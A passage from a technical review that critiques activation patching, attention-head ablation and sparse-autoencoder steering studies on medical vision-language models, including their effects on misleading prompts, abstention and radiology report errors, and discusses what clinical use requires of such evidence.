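The first row can't show that the chosen layer makes the decision. A decoder computes each layer from the activations of the layer before, so replacing them at every position turns the rest of the run into a copy of the yellow banana run. The answer should then be "yellow" whichever layer the researchers choose. (The rate is below 100% partly because the models sometimes answered "yellow" for the blue banana anyway.) The difference between image and text tokens is more useful, because it shows that at this depth almost all the relevant information was still at the image positions.

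Last-token patching can work in other experiments. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) used the same picture of a blue strawberry in both runs but changed the question from the strawberry's colour in the picture to the usual colour of strawberries. Patching the last token then changed the answer, mostly in the second half of the network. Here the runs differ only in their text, and by the later layers the last token's activations contain the information needed for the answer.

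Lietzow and colleagues also set the most influential heads, 2.5–4.8% of the total, to zero. Removing the ones that promoted the source run's answer changed 68–96% of the answers based on general knowledge to the colour in the picture, but changed only 0.8–7.5% of the answers based on the picture. They conclude that these models answer from the picture by default and need extra heads to answer from memory. When they instead selected heads using pairs that differed in the image, removing those heads changed up to 40.6% of the picture-based answers. The heads a study finds therefore depend partly on how its pairs differ.

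### Redundant components and a null result

Liu and colleagues looked for the causes of object hallucination in five general models, using POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is present in a photograph. They compared each component's effect on correct answers with its effect on hallucinated ones. Scaling down the components linked to hallucination reduced false "yes" answers by 40–76% and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. Scaling down randomly chosen components did not reduce false "yes" answers. The smallest reduction, from 5.0% to 3.0%, amounts to at most eight of the 400 test questions.

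The same edit also reduced errors about relations between objects in three of the five models, but errors about object attributes in only two. This could be a problem for radiology, where a model may correctly detect an effusion but get its size wrong.

Liu and colleagues also found that the components' functions overlap heavily. Restoring a whole group at once had, on average, 32% of the sum of the components' individual effects. Testing components one at a time can therefore be misleading. For example, if two heads carry the same information, removing either one may change nothing, even though the model needs at least one of them.

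In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Zhang (2026) found that patching had almost no effect in three general models. Zhang examined the models' POPE errors with the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to an earlier layer, and found that at least one middle layer favoured the correct answer in 68–91% of them. But copying activations from other, correctly answered questions changed none of 50 answers in one model, none of 44 in another, and at most one of 50 in the third. Zhang concludes that the middle layers encode the right answer but the output doesn't use it.

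There are two reasons to doubt this. Zhang patched only one position at a time, and patching a single position also had little effect in the banana experiment. The middle layers also may not have encoded the right answer. When the model wrongly said "no", they favoured "yes" in 95–100% of cases, but when it wrongly said "yes", they favoured "no" in fewer than 5%. Middle layers that favour "yes" regardless of the image would produce the same pattern.

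### A misleading sentence and a hidden finding

Zhu and colleagues call the two failures arbitration failure and brake failure. In an arbitration failure, the model would answer correctly from the image alone but follows a sentence that contradicts the image. This could happen if the patient's previous report mentions a chest drain that doctors have since removed. In a brake failure, the model gives a definite answer even though the relevant part of the image is hidden.

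General models also tend to accept false statements about an image. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Thube, 2025), a small study by a single researcher, found that LLaVA-1.5 agreed with 78% of obviously false statements. Telling the model to answer only from the image did not reliably help, and activation patching corrected about 23% of the errors.

Zhu and colleagues tested misleading sentences on two-answer questions from VQA-RAD and SLAKE, which are collections of questions about medical images. They chose questions that the model answered correctly and added a sentence asserting the wrong answer. They placed this sentence at the start of the prompt, before the question, or just before the answer. To test hidden findings, they covered the relevant region of the image with a black mask and told the model it could answer "unknown".

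The paper tested three sizes of Hulu-Med, the medical model described earlier, along with InternVL3.5 4B and Qwen3-VL-8B. It calls them all medical VLMs, but the last two are general-purpose models.

### How the heads were chosen

The search for arbitration heads starts with the model's preference for the wrong answer y⁻ over the correct answer y⁺:

δ = log p(y⁻) − log p(y⁺)

Zhu and colleagues ran each question with and without the misleading sentence. For each layer l, they copied activations from the clean run into the misled one and calculated how much closer this brought the preference to its clean value:

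S(l) = |δ_conflict − δ_clean| − |δ_patched(l) − δ_clean|

If δ is −3 without the sentence, 1 with it and −1 after the patch, the score is 4 − 2 = 2. They patched only eight tokens near the answer, because the extra sentence shifts the other positions. At the last layer, such a patch copies the vector from which the model computes its answer, so the score should be high there whatever caused the error. The layer where the score starts to rise is more informative. In Hulu-Med 4B, scores peaked at layers 12–17 of 36.

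Within the high-scoring layers, they set one head h to zero at a time and measured the benefit and the damage:

benefit(h) = δ_conflict − δ_without h

damage(h) = accuracy_clean − accuracy_without h

The selection kept only heads with a large benefit and little damage. For Hulu-Med 4B on VQA-RAD, six of 1,152 heads met both criteria. Choosing six heads by benefit alone reduced the share of answers that followed the misleading sentence to 6.7%, compared with 14.4% using both criteria, but it also changed more of the correct answers to wrong ones (1.8% versus 0.5%).

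The search for brake heads doesn't use patching. Zhu and colleagues reduced the output of all heads in a layer to 20% of its normal strength and measured the change in the probability of "unknown":

HR(l) = p("unknown" | layer l weakened) − p("unknown" | unchanged)

They then selected individual heads in the highest-scoring layers (31–35 in Hulu-Med 4B). On SLAKE, the arbitration heads and the brake heads did not overlap, which they take as evidence for separate mechanisms. This is weak evidence, because they looked for the two sets in different layers, and even random sets of that size would rarely share a head.

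### Fewer answers follow the misleading sentence

The table shows the percentage of answers on VQA-RAD that followed the misleading sentence. The control removes the same number of randomly chosen heads.

| Model | Position of the sentence | No heads removed | Random heads removed | Selected heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hulu-Med 4B | Before the question | 44.6% | 40.8% | 14.4% |
| Hulu-Med 4B | Just before the answer | 98.2% | 98.7% | 70.3% |
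| Hulu-Med 14B | Before the question | 10.6% | 10.4% | 6.9% |
| InternVL3.5 4B | Before the question | 21.7% | 24.0% | 7.4% |
| InternVL3.5 4B | Just before the answer | 60.6% | 77.7% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Before the question | 16.2% | 17.0% | 7.5% |

The percentages for Hulu-Med 4B are consistent with a test set of 390 questions. If so, with the misleading sentence placed before the question, removing the selected heads would have reduced the number of misled answers from 174 to 56, compared with 159 when random heads were removed. This large difference is convincing evidence that the selected heads affect whether the model follows the sentence. Removing them also worked better than fine-tuning the model to resist such sentences, which left at least 19.5% of answers misled.

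The heads explain much less when the sentence comes just before the answer. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the sentence then reaches the output by a shorter route that bypasses the selected heads. The search may also have missed redundant heads, because it removed only one head at a time.

The paper says that clean accuracy hardly changes, and supports this with the low share of correct answers that turned wrong. But that share counts only questions with a misleading sentence. On questions without one, accuracy fell from 100% to 96.4%. The edit therefore corrects about 30 of every 100 answers when there is a misleading sentence and spoils about 4 of every 100 when there isn't. On these figures, it improves overall accuracy only if more than about 11% of questions contain a misleading sentence. (This may overstate the cost, because the test includes only questions that the model originally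 got right.)

Removing random heads lowered clean accuracy to 94.9% in one of the paper's tables and 96.7% in another, so we can't tell whether the selected heads are safer to remove than random ones. The description of the data is also inconsistent with the results. According to the appendix, the team kept only questions for which the misleading sentence changed the answer, but then 100% of the unmodified model's answers would have followed the sentence, not 44.6%. The team probably required only that the model answer correctly without the sentence.

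This selection leaves out the important case in which the image alone would lead the model to a wrong answer and the text would correct it. Removing these heads could do harm in that case. Radiologists use text such as the patient's symptoms and previous reports because it is often right. Zhu and colleagues did write sentences that assert the correct answer, but used them only to select questions.

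### What the probes and the Tuned Lens add

Zhu and colleagues trained two linear probes on each layer of Hulu-Med 4B. The first predicted whether the prompt contained a misleading sentence and was almost perfect by layers 17–21. The second predicted whether the model would follow that sentence and performed best three to five layers later. Removing the arbitration heads made the second probe much less accurate but left the first intact. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model first detects the conflict and then selects an answer.

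The first part of this conclusion goes too far. The clean prompts don't contain the misleading sentence, so the probe may detect the added sentence rather than its contradiction with the image. Training it to distinguish misleading sentences from correct ones would be a better test.

They also used the Tuned Lens, which learns a small correction for each layer before applying the model's final output step. This usually makes predictions from earlier layers more reliable than the logit lens's. With a misleading sentence, the model's preference changed from the correct answer to the wrong one between layers 18 and 25. Without the arbitration heads, it stayed with the correct answer.

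This fits the location of the heads, most of which are in layers 12–22. But the paper wrongly treats the head scores, the probes and the lens as three independent signals. If removing the heads corrects the final answer, the lens must show a preference for the correct answer by the last layer, so it shows when the change happens but does not separately test the cause.

### Is the mechanism specific to medicine?

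Activation patching probably does not locate the causes of wrong clinical answers, at least when the prompt contains misleading sentences. Removing the selected heads worked about as well in InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL as in Hulu-Med, and it also worked in general language models that received no images. When Zhu and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B contradictory text along with questions about medical research, removing the selected heads reduced the share of misled answers from 53.7% to 3.7% in the best case, compared with 46.3% for random heads. These heads may therefore process claims in the prompt in general rather than conflicts between text and images.

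Heads selected for one model also work in another to some extent. When the heads selected for InternVL3.5 4B were removed from Hulu-Med 4B, the share of misled answers on VQA-RAD fell by 18 percentage points. Heads with the same layer and number have no reason to share a function in unrelated models, so these two models may have inherited the heads from the same language model. They have the same number of layers and heads, and vectors of the same length, which fits this explanation. Running the search on the parent model would test it.

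Brake heads did not transfer in this way. On SLAKE, the heads selected for Hulu-Med had no effect on InternVL3.5, and those selected for InternVL3.5 slightly reduced abstention in Hulu-Med.

The same team ran all of these comparisons, so they are not independent replications. The studies of bananas and strawberries are independent, but they used different conflicts and different ways of choosing heads. Repeating the main experiment should be easy because Zhu and colleagues have published their code. Their search on Hulu-Med 4B took 111,342 forward passes, or about 6.4 hours at the speed they report.

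### Do brake heads respond to missing evidence?

Removing the brake heads made every model abstain more often on masked SLAKE images:

| Model | No heads removed | Random heads removed | Selected heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hulu-Med 4B | 37.9% | 45.5% | 65.2% |
| Hulu-Med 7B | 44.1% | 48.8% | 61.2% |
| Hulu-Med 14B | 48.9% | 51.1% | 58.4% |
| InternVL3.5 4B | 22.6% | 16.1% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.4% | 47.7% | 55.3% |

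For Hulu-Med 4B, the figures are consistent with an increase from 50 to 86 abstentions on 132 questions. Random heads account for 10 of the 36 additional abstentions, so some of the effect may come from general damage to the model. The InternVL3.5 figures are consistent with an increase from 7 to 10 abstentions on only 31 questions, which could easily be due to chance.

Zhu and colleagues interpret the brake heads as regulating whether the evidence is sufficient. But they chose these heads because removing them makes "unknown" more likely, so we would expect more abstention even if the heads had nothing to do with evidence. Suppose that removing them adds 2 points to the score for "unknown" on every image. If "unknown" is 1 point behind the best definite answer on a masked image and 6 points behind on a clear one, only the answer for the masked image changes, so the edit would look selective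 even though it has the same effect on both scores.

Without the brake heads, accuracy on clear images fell from 100% to 90.7%, a larger drop than for the arbitration heads. On masked images, the edit changed about 44% of the definite answers to "unknown". The effect is therefore much stronger on masked images, but a constant shift could also explain this difference.

Zhu and colleagues also added noise to the relevant region instead of covering it. Removing the heads increased abstention from 1.8% to 35.5% at the lowest noise level and from 11.6% to 43.6% at the highest. The increase was 32 to 34 percentage points at every level, which looks more like a general tendency to abstain than a response to the amount of evidence. However, removing the heads can have changed at most 9.3% of the answers on clear images to "unknown", so even mild noise makes a difference.

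The paper doesn't report how many of the new abstentions on noisy images replaced correct answers. Some masked images may also still allow a correct answer. A useful control would add a constant to the score for "unknown", chosen to cause the same loss of accuracy on clear images as removing the heads. If the heads regulate evidence, removing them should turn more wrong answers, and fewer correct ones, into abstentions than adding the constant does.

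### From short answers to reports

Zhu and colleagues also tested free-text answers. On VQA-RAD, removing the arbitration heads reduced the share of Hulu-Med 4B's responses that repeated the misleading claim from 39.6% to 21.8%, while removing random heads reduced it to 35.7%. The effect therefore doesn't depend on forcing the model to choose between two words. But each response answers a single question, and Zhu and colleagues leave report writing to future work.

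Reports are harder to study with this method because each one covers many findings and has no single answer token. The preference δ also requires two competing answers, but a common error in reports is to leave a finding out. Brake heads would be especially difficult to test because a model that has become more likely to abstain could leave out a pneumothorax entirely, where a radiologist might write that the image doesn't allow one to be ruled out. Because the edit applies to every token, even a small loss of accuracy could affect several sentences in one report.

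The chest drain example would make a good test for a model that receives previous reports, such as MAIRA-2. Researchers could use the repeat scans in MIMIC-CXR to compare patients whose drain was removed between two X-rays with patients who still have one. After the edit, the model should stop mentioning drains that are gone, but keep mentioning those still in place and describing changes since the previous report.

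## Can steering improve a report without adding errors?

Removing attention heads made Hulu-Med less likely to repeat a misleading claim in a short answer. Researchers have also tried to change whole reports by steering with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. Bouzid and colleagues tried to make MAIRA-2 mention or omit a chosen concept. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, who trained dictionaries for RadVLM, LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne, tried to reduce clinical errors. In May 2026, they raised the average scores of all three models, but they published error counts only for RadVLM, which reported more false findings after steering.

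### Two ways to change an activation

Bouzid and colleagues used the simpler method, which adds a feature's direction d to the activation h:

h′ = h + α d

A positive α should add the concept and a negative one should remove it. Each time MAIRA-2 generated a new token, the team made this change at layer 15 to every token of the prompt and the report so far. They tried strengths from 1 to 100 and settled on 10 and −10, which changed the reports noticeably without making the output too abnormal. The average activation has a length of 22.34, so if d has length 1, as is usual, the added vector is about 45% as long as the average activation. Steering also changes all 1,369 tokens of each image, although the dictionary was trained on only the last of them.

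Nooralahzadeh and colleagues instead edit the list of feature strengths z that the SAE computes for each generated token. They set the strengths of harmful features to zero and double those of helpful ones, which gives a new list z′. Then they add only the difference that this edit makes to the reconstruction:

δ = decode(z′) − decode(z)

h′ = h + α δ

Replacing h with decode(z′) would lose everything that the SAE fails to reconstruct. At layer 16 of RadVLM, the reconstruction has an average cosine similarity of 0.982 to the activation, so it misses by at least √(1 − 0.982²), or 19%, of the activation's length. Steering with δ avoids this loss because both of its terms contain the same error, which cancels. When the team instead blended the edited reconstruction into the activation, performance dropped sharply once the reconstruction's share reached 25%.

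Adding d directly also avoids reconstruction error, as did the edit to MedGemma's feature for formal questions. The main practical difference is that δ depends on how active each feature already is. Doubling a strength of zero has no effect, so adding δ can't introduce a concept that the SAE doesn't detect. With α at 0.2, the value used for RadVLM, a feature "set to zero" still keeps 80% of its contribution, and a doubled one gains only 20%.

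### Steering MAIRA-2 one feature at a time

To test steering in the best case, Bouzid and colleagues chose 67 features, mostly with high detection scores. They included some frequently active features because early results suggested these were easier to steer. For each feature, they generated reports for 7,906 validation cases with and without steering. GPT-4o compared the two versions and gave one score for changes involving the steered concept (on-target) and another for all other significant changes (off-target). Both scores run from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.1 counted as a change.

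Steering changed at most 11.3% of reports only in the intended way, whichever feature was used. About 35% of reports did not change, and off-target changes were more common than on-target ones. Steering towards pleural effusion produced both kinds of change in 27.4% of cases. Steering with the features for rib fractures, scoliosis and notifying a doctor by telephone changed more than half of the reports, but almost never changed the intended concept. In one report, steering added signs of sarcoidosis, an unrelated disease, instead of scoliosis.

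The 11.3% is for a feature that represents clear lungs. In one example, MAIRA-2's original report described a new opacity in the right lung that was "concerning for pneumonia". The steered report said the lungs were clear and left the other two sentences unchanged. GPT-4o gave this 1 for on-target changes and 0 for off-target changes, the best possible scores, even though steering had removed a suspected pneumonia from the report. The experiment measures how well steering controls the report, not whether the report is accurate, because the judge never compares the steered report with the X-ray or the radiologist's report.

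The off-target rate probably overstates the harm. In one of the judge's worked examples, leaving out the remark that there is no consolidation gets an off-target score of 0.2. With a cutoff of 0.1, this counts the same as inventing a pneumothorax. Some original reports also contained little more than "No significant interval change", so any more detailed version counted as a large off-target change. The judge's instructions are also contradictory, because they define the off-target score as how far the rest of the report stayed the same but assign 1 to strong changes. The worked examples presumably made the intended meaning clear.

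On-target changes are hard to score when a concept is already present. A report that describes effusions on both sides can't gain another one, so the correct result of steering towards effusion is no change. Steering to remove a concept can only have an on-target effect on reports that mention it. If only 5% of reports mention scoliosis, even perfect removal can have an on-target effect in only 5% of cases.

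It is therefore puzzling that features with strong on-target effects in the positive direction also had strong ones in the negative direction, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Bouzid and colleagues take this as a sign that the features remain roughly linear far below the strengths at which they are normally active. But if steering worked perfectly and a share q of reports mentioned the concept, positive steering would change 1 − q of the reports and negative steering would change q, so the correlation across features would be −1.

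A positive correlation can arise if some features are easier to steer or if some labels are broader. The label "Evaluation of medical device placements and changes" fits part of many reports, so almost any disturbance could alter something that the judge counts as on-target, whether the researchers try to add the concept or remove it. Broad labels would also be consistent with the weaker correlation of 0.40 between how often a feature is active and its on-target score. Steering with random directions of the same length would help separate the two explanations, but the study has no such control. Scoring additions only in reports that lack the concept and removals only in reports that contain it would also help.

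### Choosing features by the errors they cause

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues chose features by how removing them changed the errors that GREEN counted, not by their labels. For feature j and error type t, they averaged the change across N reports:

Δ_t(j) = (1/N) Σ (errors of type t without feature j − errors of type t with it)

The four error types are false findings, missed findings, wrong locations and wrong severities. If removing a feature reduces one of these errors (negative Δ), the feature is a candidate for suppression. If removing it increases the error (positive Δ), the feature is a candidate for boosting.

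A single feature can prevent some errors and cause others. Removing feature 1925 at layer 16 of RadVLM increased missed findings by 0.37 per report but reduced location errors by 0.08. The feature is most active where the report lists incidental findings, such as old rib fractures. When a feature qualifies both as one that prevents errors and as one that causes them, the team's rule is to suppress it. As the paper describes this rule, steering would weaken the feature that does the most to prevent missed findings at that layer.

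Some of the measured effects may also be unreliable, because the screen used only 100 cases. Removing feature 20872 at the same layer added 0.23 missed findings per report, or 23 in total. But in a separate count, this feature was clearly active in only 152 of 9,951 cases, so we would expect it to be active in one or two of the 100. To account for that total, each of those cases would need to gain more than ten missed findings, while RadVLM averages 2.4 per report.

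Weak activity excluded from the count could explain part of this. The reports could also have changed for reasons unrelated to the feature, for instance if the screen generated text by random sampling or inserted the whole reconstruction instead of δ. Inserting the reconstruction might also explain why removing almost any feature at layer 24 seemed to increase false findings.

The team then steered four layers at once, using the settings that worked best on 200 validation cases. Suppressing and boosting together worked better than either alone. Each on its own made at least one metric worse in at least one model. The table shows the results on the MIMIC-CXR test set of 3,314 reports.

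| Model | α | Features per layer | GREEN, before and after | Composite, before and after | Reported relative gain in composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadVLM | 0.2 | 20 | 27.7 → 28.8 | 31.5 → 33.2 | 5.4% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 0.5 | 10 | 28.5 → 31.4 | 33.3 → 35.7 | 7.2% |
| CheXOne | 0.5 | 100 | 22.3 → 24.9 | 25.0 → 29.2 | 17.0% |

The composite is 40% GREEN, 30% RadGraph (which compares findings and anatomical terms), 20% CheXbert and 10% BERTScore (which measures similarity of wording). The GREEN gains are statistically significant for all three models. But the 17.0% composite gain reported for CheXOne doesn't match the paper's other figures. The unsteered model's four scores combine to 26.6 rather than the reported 25.0, which reduces the gain to about 10%. That would still be the largest of the three, even though CheXOne's developers had already used reinforcement learning to improve its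 reports.

### More findings, and more false ones

RadVLM's higher scores do not reflect its error counts. The team tested the same features and settings on IU-Xray, a collection from Indiana University, without retraining.

| Significant errors | MIMIC-CXR, unsteered | MIMIC-CXR, steered | Change | Change on IU-Xray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False findings | 5,305 | 6,417 | +1,112 | +223 |
| Missed findings | 7,888 | 7,234 | −654 | −850 |
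| Wrong location | 1,040 | 1,208 | +168 | +76 |
| Wrong severity | 881 | 953 | +72 | −65 |
| False comparison | 194 | 136 | −58 | −78 |
| Missed comparison | 71 | 66 | −5 | −19 |
| All | 15,379 | 16,014 | +635 | −713 |

Steering reduced missed findings but increased false ones on both MIMIC-CXR and IU-Xray. On MIMIC-CXR, it added about one false finding for every three reports and prevented one missed finding for every five. On IU-Xray, it prevented almost four missed findings for every false one it added, so total errors fell from 9,565 to 8,852. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues attribute the better result on IU-Xray to its shorter reports.

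GREEN can rise while errors increase because of how it is calculated. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, define the score as

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

and set it to 0 if no findings match. Suppose a report matches one of the radiologist's findings and misses three. It scores 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. If steering recovers one of the missed findings but invents two others, the report has two matches, two misses and two false findings. It now scores 2/(2 + 4), or 0.33, although it has four errors instead of three.

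We can also work out how many false findings the score tolerates. Let M be the number of matches and N the sum of matches and errors. Recovering a missed finding adds one match and removes one error, so N stays the same. (The steering paper wrongly has the denominator fall by one.) Each new false finding adds 1 to N. Recovering one finding at the cost of k false ones therefore leaves the score unchanged when

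(M + 1) / (N + k) = M / N

which gives k = N/M, or 1/GREEN. For a report with RadVLM's average score of 0.277, that is 3.6 false findings for each recovered one. At its IU-Xray average of 0.497, it is about 2. GREEN therefore tolerates more invention in worse reports. On MIMIC-CXR, steering added 1.7 false findings for each missed one it removed, so the score could rise easily.

Whether this is a good trade depends on the findings. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues point out that a missed pneumothorax is usually worse than a false report of a slightly enlarged heart. They argue that most of the increase comes from more complete reports and some repeated stock phrases rather than from dangerous inventions. Some of the "false" findings may be real, since radiologists leave out many findings that are visible on the X-ray. But in one published example, the steered report for a patient with a slightly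 large heart added an apparently invented compressed vertebra, which the radiologist did not mention, and GREEN fell from 1 to 0.5. In another, steering recovered a dialysis catheter that RadVLM had left out, and GREEN rose from 0.17 to 0.80. Radiologists would need to check the added findings against the images to determine how many are wrong.

GREEN is a reasonable but imperfect metric. Ostmeier and colleagues found that its count of significant errors differed from an individual radiologist's by 1.02 per report on average, compared with 0.83 between two radiologists. Its random mistakes largely average out over thousands of reports, but its systematic ones don't, and the steering team used GREEN to choose the features and tune the settings as well as to test the result. RadGraph scores rose for all three models, which is partly independent support, but CheXbert scores fell slightly for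 LLaVA-Rad on MIMIC-CXR and from 49.2 to 47.0 for RadVLM on IU-Xray.

### Do the models share their helpful features?

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that features that improve reports are largely shared across models, while features linked to errors are specific to each model. If so, researchers could apply some of what they learn about one model's helpful features to another model. But the comparison didn't test whether the features represent the same things in different models.

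For each model and layer, the team took up to 100 features to boost and up to 100 to suppress. They assigned each feature to the error type it affected most and calculated the share π_t of features assigned to each type. Then they compared the four shares for models a and b:

overlap = Σ_t min(π_t^a, π_t^b) / Σ_t max(π_t^a, π_t^b)

Suppose half of model a's helpful features mainly prevent false findings, 30% mainly prevent missed findings, and 10% mainly prevent each of the other two errors. If the shares for model b are 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, the overlap is 0.9/1.1, or 0.82. The overlap depends only on these shares, so it would still be 0.82 if one model's features responded to pacemakers and the other's to lists of normal findings.

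The table gives the average overlap across the four layers, with 95% intervals.

| Models | Features to suppress | Features to boost |
|---|---|---|
| RadVLM and LLaVA-Rad | 0.42 (0.33–0.50) | 0.65 (0.60–0.75) |
| RadVLM and CheXOne | 0.58 (0.45–0.71) | 0.75 (0.56–0.94) |
| LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne | 0.41 (0.25–0.62) | 0.75 (0.65–0.80) |

The overlap is higher for the boost features in every pair. The paper describes the difference as clear for all three, but the two intervals for RadVLM and CheXOne overlap. Each interval is also based on only four values, one per layer.

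The team's second measure, the cosine similarity between the average effects on the four error types, was above 0.9 for boost features and as low as 0.25 for suppress features. General damage could produce this pattern, because if removing almost any useful feature makes a model somewhat worse, the most common errors should increase the most. False and missed findings make up 87% of RadVLM's errors across the four types. If the other models make a similar mix of errors, their average effects would look alike whatever the features represent.

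Suppress features have smaller effects, so chance has more influence on their profiles. At layer 16 of RadVLM, removing a single feature added at most 0.37 missed findings per report but prevented only about 0.09. Repeating the comparison with randomly chosen features would show how much similarity to expect without any shared mechanism. Researchers could test for shared features directly by running two models on the same reports and looking for pairs of features that are active on the same words.

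### Compared with a prompt or a threshold

Even if steering improves a report, a simpler method might work better. In AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, almost all steering methods for general language models did far worse than prompting and fine-tuning. Bouzid and colleagues cite this result, but neither they nor Nooralahzadeh and colleagues compared steering with a better prompt. Telling the model to describe every bone and device might also recover missed findings, perhaps with fewer false ones. In the MedGemma experiment, rewriting the questions reduced contradictory answers about two-thirds as much as setting a feature to zero did.

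Fine-tuning probably improves reports more than steering does, as Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge, but it takes more compute. They estimate that their whole steering procedure took about 27 GPU-hours for RadVLM, compared with about 350 for reinforcement learning in another RadVLM study by several of the same researchers. However, removing attention heads from Hulu-Med worked better than fine-tuning against misleading sentences.

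Steering can also be switched off, which is useful when the right behaviour depends on the case. *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes steering meant to stop models from comparing an X-ray with earlier ones they never received. Retraining on reports without comparisons reduces this error, but the model then can't make valid comparisons either. Li, Liu and colleagues instead derived a steering direction from pairs of reports with and without references to the past. In BiomedGPT, a general biomedical model, steering reduced the score for such references from 0.237 to 0.189 and raised the F1 for standard findings from 0.224 to 0.321. They tested only the impression, the short summary at the end of a report.

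Li and colleagues claim that their direction doesn't change clinical content because the two are orthogonal. Their published algorithm makes the directions for different kinds of comparison, such as "improved" and "worsened", orthogonal to one another and averages them. It doesn't include directions for clinical findings, so these steps don't guarantee that the result is orthogonal to clinical content. The method was also harder to apply to LLaVA-Med, which, like MAIRA-2, puts image tokens before the text. The team suspects that this design spreads the relevant information too widely for a single direction to capture.

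For yes/no questions, the simplest alternative to steering is to move the threshold for answering "yes". Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models*, compared the two on 624 children's chest X-rays, 390 of them with pneumonia. They calculated one steering direction as the average activation for 30 statements with pneumonia minus the average for 30 without it. They made a second direction from pneumonia and normal X-rays, and a control direction from prompts that favoured "yes" or "no".

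With a fixed threshold, steering MedGemma along the pneumonia text direction raised its F1 from 0.58 to 0.87. But the yes/no control did equally well, so the gain didn't depend on anything specific to pneumonia. When each version used its best threshold, chosen on separate images, the unsteered model scored 0.89 and steering gave no reliable improvement. Steering didn't reliably improve CheXOne either, and its effects were similar to those of steering along random directions.

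The exception was Nvidia's NV-Reason-CXR-3B, whose F1 rose from 0.769 to 0.862 with the text direction and 0.873 with the image direction. But answering "yes" for every child in this test also scores 0.769, so the unsteered model apparently did no better than that at its chosen threshold. It also gave "yes" and "no" very low probabilities as first words, so a forced one-word answer may not show what it can do. Even with steering, it scored below the unsteered MedGemma.

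Results from other kinds of models are mixed. *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a 20.2% reduction in hallucinations for the general model LLaVA-1.5 on CHAIR, an image-caption benchmark. For medical language models, *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) found that activations can be used to detect hallucinations well but not to control them effectively, though it mainly tested interventions at one layer. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) proposes separate, gated interventions for sycophancy and hallucination, to leave correct answers unchanged. A gate might suit reports too, because most sentences don't need correcting.

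On MIMIC-CXR, steering seems partly to lower RadVLM's threshold for mentioning a finding, which would reduce missed findings and increase false ones. To check whether steering does more than that, researchers could adapt the threshold test by prompting the unsteered model to write more complete reports until it misses as few findings as the steered model, and then comparing how many false findings each reports.

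## What does clinical use demand of an interpretability result?

Steering raised RadVLM's average score but added false findings to its reports. Whether that is good enough depends on who uses the result and for what. Wesp and colleagues, for example, write that physicians have to justify decisions, detect failure modes and document their reasoning. A named feature might help a developer find a failure mode, but it can't justify a diagnosis, which has to rest on evidence from the patient.

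### Developers, regulators and radiologists

A developer mainly needs leads on possible faults in a model. Metzger and colleagues suggest that if a model recommends an unsafe drug, an internal analysis might reveal whether it ignored an allergy mentioned in the prompt or had learned a false association in training. The two faults need different repairs. A developer can tolerate false leads, since checking 100 suspicious features may be worth the effort even if only ten point to real faults. A plausible label and an ablation with a control are enough to start with, and the developer can test the repair on other patients before releasing it. The background feature that Nakka found in a mammography model is one such lead.

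A regulator or a hospital buying the product usually needs evidence that a fault is absent, which is much harder to get from an SAE's dictionary than evidence that one is present. Suppose a company claims that its model doesn't rely on chest drains to detect pneumothorax. Finding no drain feature is weak support, because the SAE could have missed one. The company should show that the model detects pneumothorax about equally well with and without a drain, on data from hospitals that played no part in its development. It should choose the test and the acceptable difference before seeing the results. An internal analysis can help the company decide which comparisons to make, but the comparisons are still necessary.

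A radiologist has to decide whether to accept a sentence the model wrote about one patient. Suppose 90% of the X-rays that activate a pneumothorax feature show a pneumothorax. That would be an excellent feature for a developer, but one in ten of the radiologist's patients with an active feature would have no pneumothorax, and the radiologist couldn't tell from the label which ones. Even when the feature is active, the model may have written the sentence because of the previous report.

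Checking that an explanation is faithful for a particular patient therefore requires an intervention on that patient's case. The software could set the feature to zero, generate the report again and check whether the sentence disappears, then do the same with a few control features of similar strength. This takes only a few extra runs of the model. The test would show why the model wrote the sentence, but the sentence could still be false, for example if the model mistook a skin fold for the edge of a collapsed lung.

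### A better average with more missed pneumothoraces

Not all errors matter equally in medicine, and average scores can hide the worst ones. Suppose we have 10,000 X-rays and a steering edit that makes a model better at reporting effusions but worse at reporting pneumothoraces:

| Finding | Cases | Missed before the edit | Missed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | 2,000 | 600 | 480 |
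| Pneumothorax | 100 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 2,100 | 620 | 530 |

The edit reduces missed findings by about 15%, but the model now misses half of all pneumothoraces instead of a fifth. It prevents 120 missed effusions and causes 30 missed pneumothoraces, so it does net harm if missing a pneumothorax is more than four times as bad as missing an effusion.

A typical test might not reveal this. A random sample of 500 X-rays would contain about five pneumothoraces, and we'd expect the model to miss one of them before the edit and two or three after it. About 40 cases would usually be enough to detect such a large drop, but finding them by random sampling would take around 4,000 X-rays. It is much easier to collect pneumothorax cases on purpose and report the results on them separately.

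False findings also have costs, and the right balance differs between findings. If a missed finding costs m and a false one costs c, mentioning the finding is worthwhile when its probability exceeds

c / (c + m)

If missing a pneumothorax is 19 times as bad as wrongly reporting one, the model should mention it at any probability above 5%. If the two errors are equally bad, as they might be for a slightly enlarged heart, the threshold is 50%. An edit that makes a model more likely to mention every finding can't suit both cases, and a score like GREEN, which counts all significant errors equally, can't be used to choose between the two thresholds.

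Rare conditions are also where dictionaries are least trustworthy, as Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic experiment suggested. Researchers can test for this without naming any features by training a linear probe to detect a rare condition from the model's original activations, then applying it to the SAE's reconstructions. If the probe finds 80% of cases in the originals but only 30% in the reconstructions, the dictionary has lost most of the information about the condition, so we would learn little from its features about how the model handles such patients.

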